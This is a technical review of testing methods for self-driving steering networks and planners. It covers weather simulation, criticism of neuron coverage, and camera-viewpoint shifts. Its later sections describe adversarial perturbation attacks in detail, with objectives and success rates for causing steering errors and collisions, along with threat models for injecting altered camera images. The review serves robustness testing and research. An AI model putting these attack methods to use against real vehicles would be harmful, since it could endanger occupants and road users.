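Zhang and colleagues found DeepTest's simulated weather unconvincing. Its rain is a set of lines drawn over the picture, while real rain also wets the camera and blurs the view. Its fog looks like a dimmed image mixed with smoke. They argue that when a network fails on such a picture, it is hard to tell whether the network or the test is at fault. No simple filter can produce snow, because snow changes the road, the trees and the sky in different ways.

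DeepRoad uses UNIT, an existing type of generative adversarial network. Such a network has a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real photographs. Training the two against each other makes the generator's images gradually harder to detect. UNIT does not require pairs of photographs showing the same place in two kinds of weather.

UNIT has an encoder $E$ and a generator $G$ for each kind of weather. An encoder reduces an image to a compact code, and training pushes both encoders to use the same code for the same scene. The snow generator can then draw a scene that only the clear-weather encoder has processed:

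$$x_{\text{snow}} = G_{\text{snow}}(E_{\text{clear}}(x_{\text{clear}}))$$

Training uses three penalties. The first applies when an image encoded and decoded for the same weather differs from the original. The second applies when the discriminator classifies a generated image as fake. The third applies when an image converted to snow and back differs from the original, which discourages the generator from moving the road or deleting a tree.

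The clear images came from two Udacity recordings. To train the generators on bad weather, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames from a single 29-minute YouTube video of heavy snow and 1,000 from a single video of hard rain lasting just over an hour. They removed frames that showed the wipers.

The test compares a network's steering angle for the original image with its angle for the snowy or rainy copy, and counts an inconsistency when the two differ by more than a fixed amount. Unlike DeepTest's relation, this rule can't count an error the network already made on the original image as an effect of the weather. But a network passes if its angle is equally wrong for both images.

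| Weather | Network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues do not say whether these angles are at the steering wheel or the front wheels, or how many images each test contained. Autumn's 11,635 inconsistencies in snow must include frames from the longer recording, which has 15,212 frames. All the rain counts would fit into the shorter recording of 5,614 frames, so the rows for snow and rain may not be comparable.

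Autumn's row for rain is suspicious because exactly as many images exceed 10 degrees as exceed 40, so the output never changed by an amount in between. This pattern is more consistent with meaningless input than with a network that is only less accurate in rain, which would make errors of many sizes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it uses no history, but the optical flow it steers by already draws on earlier frames. UNIT converts each frame separately, so if the rain texture differs from one frame to the next, the flow calculation will detect motion that did not occur on the road. Autumn's result may therefore reflect a mismatch between DeepRoad's images and the network's input.

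The results for Chauffeur are more credible, because its counts fall steadily as the threshold rises and DeepTest also found it vulnerable using entirely different rain images. Rwightman was the most stable of the three in both kinds of weather, although it ranked below the other two in Udacity's contest. A network that has low error in clear weather is therefore not necessarily stable in bad weather.

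Zhang and colleagues judged the realism of their images by eye. NVIDIA's experience with its simulator suggests that this is not enough, because its networks responded to pixel-level effects that people could not see. An image generator may also produce such effects, and a network could be reacting to them instead of to the snow.

### Neuron coverage and its critics

However good the altered images are, a tester also has to decide when there are enough of them. For ordinary software, one guide is code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. A bug in a line that never runs can't show up. This measure is useless for neural networks, because a single image runs all the code. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead:

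$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{number of neurons activated by at least one test image}}{\text{total number of neurons}}$$

A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds a threshold. In a convolutional layer, DeepTest treats each feature map as one neuron and uses the map's average as that neuron's output.

In support of neuron coverage as a measure, Pei and colleagues showed that ten random images ran 100 percent of the code in the driving networks but activated at most 3.9 percent of the neurons, at a threshold of 0.75. In a digit classifier, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared about 46, so neurons respond to what is in the picture. Tian and colleagues reported that coverage also varies with the steering output, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Epoch but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. Even such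 weak correlations are statistically significant with thousands of images. A correlation with the steering angle also doesn't show that coverage is related to steering errors.

The most direct objection is that high coverage can be too easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100 percent coverage, and its own tests found further failures after coverage was complete. Similarly, in DeepTest's results, one of Rambo's three subnetworks reached 97 percent coverage with 100 unaltered images. Measured coverage also depends heavily on the activation threshold. The DeepTest paper reports a threshold of 0.2 for all its experiments, but the released code for Chauffeur uses 0.1 for the convolutional part and 0.4 for the LSTM.

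A more serious objection to neuron coverage comes from an example Pei and colleagues used to support it. In the example, a classifier has one neuron for "nose" and one for "red", and mistakes a clown's red nose for a car. They wrote that ordinary tests miss this error because red noses are rare. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so a photograph of a face would cover the first neuron and a photograph of a red car the second, without any test of a red nose.

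Pei and colleagues found that adversarial images, which are designed to cause large errors, covered about as few neurons as random test images. They presented this as a shortcoming of adversarial testing, but it also means that a network can fail badly while its neuron coverage is ordinary.

Several teams have since examined whether neuron coverage is related to the quality of a network. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites a study by Harel-Canada and colleagues, who ask in its title whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure for testing.

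When Pei and colleagues switched on DeepXplore's coverage term for digit images, it found fewer disagreements (776 instead of 871 in one run), but the images differed more from the originals, with the average pixel distance rising from 238 to 283. Defenders of the coverage term can reply that its purpose was always variety rather than the number of failures. However, the larger distance shows that the search altered the images more strongly, which doesn't necessarily mean it found more kinds of fault.

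Others accepted the criticism and tried to build a better measure. The most ambitious attempt, published by Yuan and colleagues in 2023, drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show that this measure can fall when a tester adds images. If two images produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set tests everything the smaller one did.

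Yuan and colleagues had proposed to update the score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order in which images are added. Starting with ±5 and adding ±10 gives 62.5, while the reverse order gives 100 for the same four images. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order alone could lower the score by up to 10.42 percent. The new score also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. The crude threshold is better here, because a neuron that has once exceeded it stays covered. Kim and colleagues grant that the new score may still help in generating test images. The same seems true of neuron coverage, which can guide a search toward unusual images, but a high percentage is no evidence that a steering network is safe.

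### Moving the camera on newer planners

The networks in these tests date from 2016 and 2017. Current end-to-end systems usually take images from several cameras around the car and output a planned trajectory. The later PilotNet also output a trajectory, but used a single camera. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such planners tolerate a change in camera position, as would happen if a manufacturer moved the software from a sedan to a van.

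The recordings come from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Software reconstructs each scene in three dimensions and renders it from a new viewpoint. The camera moves relative to the car, but the car stays where it was on the road, so the human driver's path is still a valid reference. This avoids the labeling problem with DeepTest's shifted images. The table gives the average distance in meters between the planned and recorded paths.

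| Planner | Original view | Tilted by −10° | Raised 1 m | Lowered 0.7 m | Moved 1 m lengthwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.57 |
| World4Drive | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 5.01 | 7.10 |
| World4Drive, modified by Hashimoto and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 6.61 |
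| VR-Drive | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| AD-MLP (no camera) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

World4Drive is the most accurate of the camera-based planners on the original images, but by far the worst when the camera moves one meter along the length of the car. The share of its planned paths that would hit something then rises from 0.26 to 6.4 percent. VR-Drive, which was trained on rendered views from many camera positions, hardly degrades, though some of its advantage may come from its exposure to rendered images in training. Most of the changes also have little effect on VAD. The sensitivity is therefore avoidable, but it still occurs in newer and larger systems.

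Hashimoto and colleagues also found the cause of the largest failure. Their planner receives the camera's mounting position as an additional input and uses it to calculate where each pixel lies in space. When they gave it the images from the moved cameras with the old camera positions, the error dropped from 6.61 to 0.51 meters. The changed pixels had therefore done almost no harm, and the planner had failed because it was given the correct new positions after training with only one set. This result does not carry over to DAVE-2, which has no such input.

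AD-MLP, in the last row, has the lowest error of all, even though it uses only the car's own motion and no images. A planner could therefore look robust in this test by relying less on its cameras.

### From altered frames to driving

An early blog review of DeepXplore, *Paper Summary* (2017), raised an objection that applies to all these tests. A self-driving system may tolerate an occasional mistake on a single image, because the next image arrives a moment later. The car assumed earlier drives at 15 meters per second with a camera that records 20 frames per second. A 30-degree steering-wheel error on one frame would turn it only about half a degree off course, even if the wheels could respond instantly. The same error on 20 frames in a row would produce the 1.4-meter drift calculated earlier. DeepTest and DeepRoad would count 20 isolated errors and 20 consecutive ones the same way.

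Fog and snow last across many frames, so errors in real weather are more likely to persist than the objection assumes. Researchers could check this in a recording by measuring how long each run of violations lasts and whether the errors within it point in the same direction. These measurements would indicate danger far better than the total number of violations. None of the three studies from 2017 and 2018 reports them.

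A recording can't reproduce what happens after the first error, because the next frame still shows the road from the human driver's position. The test can therefore overstate the danger of an error that the network would have corrected, and understate the danger of one that would have grown. This is one reason to take seriously the finding by Codevilla and colleagues that prediction error on recordings does not necessarily reflect how well a network drives.

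These tests are most useful as an inexpensive way to look for weaknesses. They gave good reason to suspect that Chauffeur performs poorly in rain, and they showed that a planner can depend on the exact position of its cameras. A test that finds no weakness provides much weaker evidence, because it covers only the changes that someone thought of and could simulate realistically.

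## Perturbations computed to cause the largest steering error

An algorithm can search for the image change that alters the steering output most within a size limit, so a tester does not have to think of changes such as fog or a moved camera. The result, called an adversarial perturbation, is usually a faint, grainy pattern that weather would not produce. It shows how wrong the output can be when the image looks almost unchanged, but it gives little idea of how a network drives in fog.

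### From changing a label to moving a number

Researchers first developed these attacks for image classifiers, where the aim is to make the network choose a wrong category. A steering network has no categories, so the attacker looks for the perturbation $\eta$ that solves

$$\max_{\eta}\; d\,\bigl(f(x+\eta)-f(x)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i|\eta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $f(x)$ is the steering output, and $\varepsilon$ is the maximum change allowed to any pixel value. The direction $d$ is +1 for an attack to the right and −1 for one to the left. The direction hardly matters on a single image, but over many frames, errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel out. Some attacks aim for a particular output instead, such as $f(x) + 0.3$.

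The formula measures deviation from the network's own output, so a perturbation that corrects a mistake also counts as a success. Chernikova and colleagues instead maximized the squared error relative to the human driver's steering $y$. The gradient of that error is $2(f(x)-y)\nabla f(x)$, which is zero when the network agrees exactly with the driver. Otherwise, their attack first pushes the steering further in the direction of the network's existing error.

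Some attacks penalize the $L_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, instead of capping the change to each value. Dividing this distance by the square root of the number of values gives the typical change per value, which is roughly comparable to a cap.

### How the search works

The gradient-sign method takes the single step that would cause the largest steering error if the network were linear. Iterative versions take several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each, so they can account for how it changes along the way.

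Optimization attacks let the size vary. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, adapted one that minimizes

$$\|\eta\|_2 + J\bigl(f(x+\eta),\, f(x)+\Delta\bigr)$$

where $J$ is the network's training error and $\Delta$ is the desired change in steering. The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second pulls the output toward the target.

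A generative attack trains a second network to produce the perturbations. Training is slow, but the trained network needs only one quick pass per image. Training it against a discriminator, as DeepRoad does with its image generator, helps make the perturbed images resemble real photographs.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes steering errors on many images. The attacker can build it up image by image, each time adding the smallest change that makes it work on the new image, or minimize the sum of the losses on all the images together. *Adversarial Driving* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2021) introduces both an image-specific and a universal attack on a network that outputs a steering angle.

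For any single image, the best image-specific perturbation causes at least as much steering error as a universal one of the same size, because the attacker could use the universal one on that image. If a universal perturbation causes more error in an experiment, either it was larger or the image-specific search did not find the best perturbation.

Attacks that depend on a classifier's decision boundary or class probabilities can't be applied directly to networks that predict a steering angle. Deng and colleagues left out Carlini and Wagner's well-known attack for this reason. Chernikova and colleagues had already adapted it by replacing its classification term with the squared steering error.

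### How small a change is enough

Chernikova and colleagues trained two networks, one of them a version of Epoch, on Udacity's images scaled down to 128 by 128 pixels. They first used both networks to classify images as left, straight or right, and tried to alter each of 300 images so that the network would choose each of the two wrong directions. For Epoch, all 600 attempts succeeded within an $L_2$ distance of 0.82. An image of this size has 49,152 values between 0 and 1, so the root-mean-square change per value was at most 0.82/√49,152 = 0.0037, about one brightness step out of 255.

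The other network, which they call the NVIDIA model, needed distances of up to 121. They suggest its greater complexity makes it more robust. But by the same calculation, a distance of 121 changes the typical value by 0.55, more than half the range from black to white. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the altered images as very similar to the originals, only darker. Perhaps they measured this network's distances on a scale from 0 to 255. If so, the typical change would be about half a brightness step, and the NVIDIA model would be the more fragile of the two.

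The network is also a poor stand-in for DAVE-2 because it has 467 million parameters, about 1,850 times as many. That count is consistent with all of its convolutions having stride 1, which would give the first fully connected layer 802,816 inputs instead of the 1,152 in DAVE-2.

For networks that predict the steering angle as a continuous number, Chernikova and colleagues report results only for Epoch, on 100 images. The squared error grew by a factor of 2.4 on the median image, so the error itself grew by a factor of about 1.6. On a tenth of the images, the squared error grew more than 20-fold. The median perturbation had an $L_2$ distance of 0.05, or 0.06 brightness steps per pixel value. If the attack spreads this change evenly, rounding to the whole brightness steps of an ordinary 8-bit image would erase it.

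The steering errors are small too. In the published example, the output changes from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. These angles are Udacity's labels multiplied by 25. If the labels are radians at the steering wheel, as their size suggests, the real change is 4.6 degrees. With the car dimensions assumed earlier, an error of that size lasting one second at 15 meters per second would move the car sideways by about 20 centimeters.

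The largest squared error after the attack was 0.014, less than half the average of 0.03 that Chernikova and colleagues report for the same network without any attack. Either the 100 images were unusually easy, or the 0.03 is an RMSE, a mix-up also found in the DeepTest paper. If they had put less weight on keeping the perturbation small, the attack might have caused larger errors.

### Five attacks on three networks

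Deng and colleagues tested whether larger deviations are possible. They trained three networks: Epoch, a network modeled on DAVE-2, and VGG16, a standard image classifier whose last layer they replaced with a small network that outputs steering. Their version of DAVE-2 has 6.3 million parameters, 25 times as many as the original. All three networks had an RMSE of 0.09 to 0.11 on Udacity's test set, compared with 0.207 for always steering straight.

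An attack counted as successful if it moved the output by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. The scale is probably still radians, because the RMSE for always steering straight is nearly the same as for the original labels. If so, 0.3 is about 17 degrees at the steering wheel. Under the same assumptions as before, an error of that size moves the car 80 centimeters sideways in one second at 15 meters per second. The table shows the success rates with white-box access.

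| Attack | Type | Epoch | DAVE-2 version | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | five gradient-sign steps | 59.2% | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| Opt | optimization | 91.2% | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Opt_uni | optimization, universal | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| AdvGAN | generative | 100% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| AdvGAN_uni | generative, universal | 99.8% | 96.4% | 96.3% |

VGG16, the largest network at 68 million parameters, resisted the gradient-sign attack (IT-FGSM) best. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that complex networks are more robust to simple attacks. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Epoch has five times as many parameters as the DAVE-2 version and was almost twice as vulnerable. The other four attacks succeeded on at least 95.8 percent of VGG16's images, so a developer who tried only IT-FGSM would have wrongly judged the network fairly safe.

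The attacks did not share a size limit, so the table is not a fair ranking. IT-FGSM used a step parameter of 0.01, or 2.6 brightness levels. AdvGAN could change a value by up to 0.3, or 76 brightness levels, and Opt penalized size but had no fixed limit. Opt_uni did at least as well as Opt on all three networks, which shows that its perturbations were larger or that the search for individual images stopped too early. Deng and colleagues noted that Opt_uni distorted the images more.

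They also used 0.3 as both the threshold and the target $\Delta$. On their example image, Opt moved Epoch's output by 0.309, just past the target, while Opt_uni moved it by 0.716. They report that success rates for all five attacks start to fall at a threshold of 0.3. For Opt at least, this probably reflects the chosen target more than how far the output could have moved.

When Deng and colleagues amplified the generative perturbations by a factor of five, the patterns resembled the yellow and white lane lines in the original image. This suggests that the attack works partly by faking or hiding the lane markings the network uses to steer.

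*AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on complete driving systems, criticizes measuring an attack's success by steering deviation, because a large deviation on one frame does not necessarily lead to a traffic violation. A universal perturbation applies the same pattern to every frame, which makes a lasting error more plausible.

### One perturbation for a whole clip

UniAda, the attack that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024 (a different team from DeepRoad's), computes one perturbation for a driving clip and aims to disturb steering and acceleration together. For each frame $x$ and each control $i$, it minimizes

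$$L_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\exp\left(-\frac{d_i}{\beta}\bigl(m_i(x+\tau)-m_i(x)\bigr)\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the perturbation, $m_i$ is the network's output for that control, $d_i$ is the chosen direction and $\beta$ is a constant. The exponential makes the loss steepest for frames whose output has barely moved, so the search concentrates on those instead of pushing a few easy frames ever further. UniAda adds up the losses for all frames and both controls. It also adjusts the weight of each control during the search, because otherwise the one that is easier to disturb would dominate.

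Two of the three networks, CILR and CILRS, were trained in a simulator and published by Codevilla and colleagues in 2019. The third, Oinar and Kim's MotionTransformer, was trained on Udacity's recordings. Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 2 brightness steps on simulated clips and 5 on real ones, and always aimed to shift the predictions toward the right and toward acceleration. The table gives the average deviation in those directions, in degrees of steering and km/h. A dash means the attack targets only steering.

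| Attack | CILRS | CILR | MotionTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAda | 29.2° / 22.3 | 25.6° / 19.6 | 3.5° / 11.0 |
| UniEqual (UniAda with equal weights) | 22.2° / 21.9 | 22.6° / 17.4 | 3.1° / 1.1 |
| DeepManeuver | 22.6° / – | 17.0° / – | 0.6° / – |
| DeepBillboard | 20.1° / – | 15.9° / – | 1.1° / – |
| Perturbation Attack (one per image) | 16.6° / 18.9 | 13.3° / 15.0 | 2.7° / 1.5 |
| Gradient sign, one step (one per image) | 1.0° / 10.8 | 0.7° / 7.4 | 1.1° / −0.4 |

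DeepManeuver and DeepBillboard were at a disadvantage because they are methods for altering a billboard or patch in the scene, but Zhang and colleagues applied them to the whole image.

The bottom row is further evidence that these networks do not respond linearly to changes in the input image. One gradient-sign step moved CILRS's steering by 1 degree, while UniAda moved it by 29 degrees within the same limit. In a linear network, the single step would have come much closer to UniAda's result. UniAda also moved the steering more than the attack that computes a separate perturbation for each image, so that attack evidently did not find the worst perturbation for individual frames.

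Attacking both controls at once did not weaken the attack on steering. A version of UniAda aimed only at steering changed CILRS's steering angle by 23.7 degrees. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two goals share useful patterns, though a better search may account for part of the difference.

The attack affected MotionTransformer much less, even with a looser limit on the perturbation. MotionTransformer also takes optical flow as input, which the attack left unchanged. In a real car, the flow comes from the same camera images, so a perturbation would usually affect it too. A deviation of 3.5 degrees at the steering wheel would move the car assumed here about 17 centimeters sideways in one second at 15 meters per second. Deviations varied widely around the average, exceeding 3.5 degrees in only a third of the frames and 28 degrees in 5 percent.

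Zhang and colleagues use "universal" in a narrow sense, since they tested each perturbation on the same frames they used to compute it. The 14 clips have 15 to 66 frames each, and the three from Udacity would last about one second each at the original frame rate. The results show that one pattern can disturb a whole short clip, but not that it would still work farther along the road.

### Planners that choose from a list

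CILR and CILRS use the much deeper ResNet, so the weakness is not limited to small steering networks. In *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked end-to-end systems by adding noise where one module passes its results to the next. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) misled SimLingo, a driving system built on a language model, on 87 percent of daytime images. They counted only attacks that led to a collision, a departure from the road or a large lane deviation.

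Some recent planners fail by a different mechanism. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong et al., 2026) studied four planners that start from a fixed list of 20 to 16,384 candidate trajectories. The network scores each candidate from the camera images, and the car follows the highest-scoring one, with no later check to reject a dangerous choice.

Unlike a steering output, the choice may not change at all under a small perturbation, while a slightly larger one makes the planner jump to an entirely different path. Suppose a safe trajectory leads a dangerous one by 0.2. If a perturbation can move each score by at most 0.09, the order can't change, because the gap closes by at most 0.18. If it can move each score by 0.11, the order may change. The planner thus has a margin, as a classifier does, but with thousands of similar candidates it can be very thin. (One of the four planners, DiffusionDrive,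 also adjusts its 20 candidates to the image, so its output can shift gradually as well.)

Bouzidi and colleagues prove a limit on how far the scores can move when the image features change, so changes below a certain size can't cause a switch. Their theorem also claims that a large enough change is sufficient to cause one, but the proof doesn't show this. The evidence that the margins are thin in practice comes from their experiments.

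Choosing the highest score is a discrete step with no useful gradient. Their attack, DERAIL, therefore replaces the chosen trajectory with a weighted average of all candidates:

$$\hat{\tau} = \sum_{v} \frac{e^{\beta \ell_v}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \ell_j}}\,\tau^{(v)}$$

where $\ell_v$ is the score of candidate trajectory $\tau^{(v)}$. As $\beta$ grows, the average approaches the planner's real choice. DERAIL then pushes this average toward driving straight ahead regardless of traffic, drifting sideways and braking abruptly. It changes only the front camera's image, by up to 8 brightness steps per value. The table shows the share of scenes in which the chosen trajectory led to a collision that was the car's fault.

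| Planner | Candidates | No attack | Generic gradient attack | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 11.3% | 29.8% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 9.5% | 30.7% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 7.9% | 8.0% | 25.8% |

The generic attack maximizes the planner's training error within the same size limit, so the difference comes from the attacks' objectives. A large training error is not necessarily dangerous. The planner with the longest list of candidates had the fewest collisions under attack, which counts against the idea that more candidates always make a planner more vulnerable. That planner also combines several safety-related scores, which may have helped. DERAIL also works with fewer than the full 8 steps. In a separate test on GTRS-Aug, an attack limited to 2 steps raised the collision rate from 11 to 30 percent.

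The collision rates are more informative than DERAIL's reported success rate of 100 percent, which counts any drop in the overall driving score as a success. An attack on DiffusionDrive's image features had a 44 percent success rate by this measure, even though the average driving score rose slightly.

Software simulates the car following each chosen trajectory, but the planner never receives an image from the car's new position, so DERAIL still tests it only on recorded images.

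### Attacking a network without its weights

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can compute a perturbation on a substitute network and try it on the target. Researchers say the perturbation transfers if it works there too. Keeping a network secret offers little protection when perturbations transfer well. Otherwise, the attacker has to obtain the network itself, for instance by extracting it from a car. Manufacturers often install the same software in many cars, so one extraction could expose them all.

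Deng and colleagues found that attacks computed on one steering model transferred poorly to others. They tested only three of their five attacks this way, because the other two, IT-FGSM and Opt, need the target model's own gradients for every image.

| Computed on | Tried on | Opt_uni | AdvGAN | AdvGAN_uni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | DAVE-2 version | 5.4% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| Epoch | VGG16 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
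| DAVE-2 version | Epoch | 9.8% | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| DAVE-2 version | VGG16 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 | Epoch | 3.9% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| VGG16 | DAVE-2 version | 30.0% | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The average is about 4 percent, and the paper advises developers to keep their networks confidential. The measure is strict, since a perturbation that moved every output by 0.29 would score zero. However, the single high figure of 30 percent may come from Opt_uni's larger distortions, which could disturb any network. A comparison with random noise of the same size would have shown whether it did.

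Attacks often transfer well between classifiers, so Deng and colleagues suggest that regression networks may fit the same data in more varied ways. However, attacks can also transfer between regression models. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019) tested two different models that estimate a number from brain recordings, and perturbations computed on either one also worked on the other.

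The similarity between the two networks seems to matter more. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) explains that white-box perturbations tend to exploit the image regions and gradients that one model relies on. Bouzidi and colleagues found almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, which use different image-processing networks and resolutions. Some of the effect transferred between GTRS planners, which share both. A perturbation computed on GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's driving score from 0.86 to 0.78, whereas one computed on GTRS-Dense itself lowered it to 0.57.

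*Beyond Crash* (2026) gives the clearest case of good transfer between models. Its attack patches, computed on one version of a driving model, worked about as well on another version with the same image-processing network but different later layers. An attacker with an older version of the software might therefore be able to attack a newer one. However, similar designs don't guarantee good transfer. Zhang and colleagues found only weak transfer from CILRS to CILR, which differ mainly in an extra output that predicts speed.

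Zeng and colleagues report that their images transfer well even between quite different systems, and argue that an attacker needs to know only that the target contains a Transformer, a widely used type of network. Their images do not have to stay within a fixed limit per pixel, which may help them transfer. Each image is computed with the gradients of a Transformer-based system, so the attacker still needs a suitable substitute for the target.

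### Who could edit a car's camera images?

All these attacks require changing the images that a car's camera sends to its computer, which an outsider would not ordinarily be able to do. Deng and colleagues assume that malware enters with a software update and intercepts the images. Chernikova and colleagues assume that the attacker controls one of the car's electronic control units and sends false camera messages over the CAN bus, the internal network that links these units. The classic CAN bus is probably too slow for video, because it carries at most one megabit per second and a single uncompressed frame at Udacity's resolution contains more than seven megabits.

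An attacker with that much access could probably send false steering commands without computing a perturbation. Both teams answer that a subtle change to the image is harder to notice, both for a person looking at it and for intrusion-detection software. Stealth might also matter after a crash, because the recorded images would look normal and investigators might blame the network. This makes the attack more attractive to a patient attacker, though gaining access is still the hard part.

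A second obstacle is speed, because a camera that records 20 frames per second leaves 50 milliseconds to perturb each one. Zeng and colleagues needed 6.7 seconds per image, Chernikova and colleagues 5 to 25 seconds, and DERAIL 1 to 2 seconds. Even Deng and colleagues' optimization attack added at least 100 milliseconds. A universal perturbation avoids this delay because the malware only has to add the same stored pattern to every frame.

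Attackers can avoid the break-in by changing the scene, with painted lines on the road or a printed billboard, but this usually weakens the effect. When Bouzidi and colleagues digitally pasted a computed patch onto a vehicle ahead, DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 1.3 to 13.6 percent, about a third of the rate when they attacked the whole front image.

The objection matters less for testing, because developers have their own weights and can run any white-box attack. Bouzidi and colleagues similarly justify assuming full access as the strongest case a defender should plan for. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case steering error, while formal verification gives an upper bound. A failed attack does not show that a network is robust, because a different attack may succeed. One attack on VGG16 had a success rate of 16.2 percent, and another had a rate of 99.9 percent.

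The worst-case steering error doesn't show how often a network will fail on the road, because random camera noise has far less effect than computed perturbations. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) points out that most demonstrations of such attacks concern perception separately from vehicle control.

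## Driving tests in simulators

In a simulator, researchers can see whether a steering network's wrong output leads to a crash or only to a wobble that the network soon corrects, which they can't learn by testing it on stored images.

### How steering errors build up

Suppose a perturbation shifts the network's output, the curvature $1/r$, by $\Delta\kappa$, and the error lasts while the car drives a distance $s$. The sideways displacement then follows the formula behind the earlier drift estimates:

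$$y \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\kappa\, s^2$$

An error of 0.002 per meter is about a third of a degree at the front wheels of the car assumed earlier. If it lasts two seconds at 20 meters per second, the car covers 40 meters and ends up ½ × 0.002 × 40² = 1.6 meters off its intended path. On most roads, that puts part of the car in the next lane.

If the same error occurs in only one frame at 30 frames per second, the car drives 0.67 meters with the wrong steering, which turns it by 0.0013 radians. This moves it about 5 centimeters sideways over the next 40 meters, while the network receives 60 more images from which to correct the course. The deviation may be even smaller because a car's wheels can turn only so fast. Von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023) point out in *DeepManeuver* that this limits the effect of one wrong output before the next one replaces it.

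Feedback can also limit a lasting error. NVIDIA's training labels steer an off-center car back with a curvature of roughly $d/v^2$, where $d$ is its distance from the center and $v$ is its speed. At 20 meters per second, this correction reaches 0.002 when the car is 0.8 meters off center. If a perturbation adds a constant 0.002 to the predicted curvature and the network otherwise responds as trained, the car should settle about 0.8 meters to one side instead of continuing to drift. This rough estimate fails if the perturbation also hides the lane markings that the correction depends on.

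The danger of a steering error also depends on when it happens. A car 0.8 meters off center may be safe on a wide, straight road but not in a narrow bend, where it also has less time to recover.

### Does error on recorded images predict driving?

In a 2018 study, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 steering networks in the simulator CARLA and compared each network's error on recordings with how well it drove. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of data, from 12 minutes to 80 hours. Each received the image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and predicted only the steering. The team measured driving by counting how many of 25 trips each network completed in a town and weather not included in its training. They tested every network at several stages of training, then discarded the half of the results with the highest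 error on recordings.

The table shows how strongly each error measure correlated with the share of completed trips, on a scale from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (perfect prediction).

| Error measure on recordings | Strength of correlation |
|---|---|
| MSE, forward camera | 0.39 |
| MSE, forward camera, with disturbances to the driver's steering | 0.54 |
| MSE, forward camera and two side cameras | 0.77 |
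| Mean absolute error, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Share of frames with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |
| Share of frames wrong by more than a set fraction of the driver's angle | 0.64 |

A correlation of 0.39 means that the MSE accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in driving. Three of the networks had almost the same MSE in the new town, 0.0065 or 0.0066, yet completed 4, 36 and 56 percent of their trips. The MSE may predict driving better across all the networks, because discarding the worst results narrows the range of errors, which usually lowers a correlation. But developers choose among their better networks, and the MSE is a weak predictor of how well those drive.

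Pomerleau noted that recordings of good driving lack views from a misaligned car. The side cameras help by supplying those views. Disturbing the steering during recording also helps, because the data then includes recoveries.

Codevilla and colleagues also added up each network's errors over successive frames, weighted by speed, so that errors in opposite directions cancelled out. This is close to the drift calculation above, but it did not improve the correlation, which counts against the argument that lasting errors matter most. One likely reason is that errors that last in a recording may not last in driving, where the view changes as soon as the car moves. Another is that a brief error can be enough to cause a crash. In the team's closest comparison, two networks had similar errors overall, but one made a large mistake in a turn. That network crashed on every trip, usually because it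 turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most trips.

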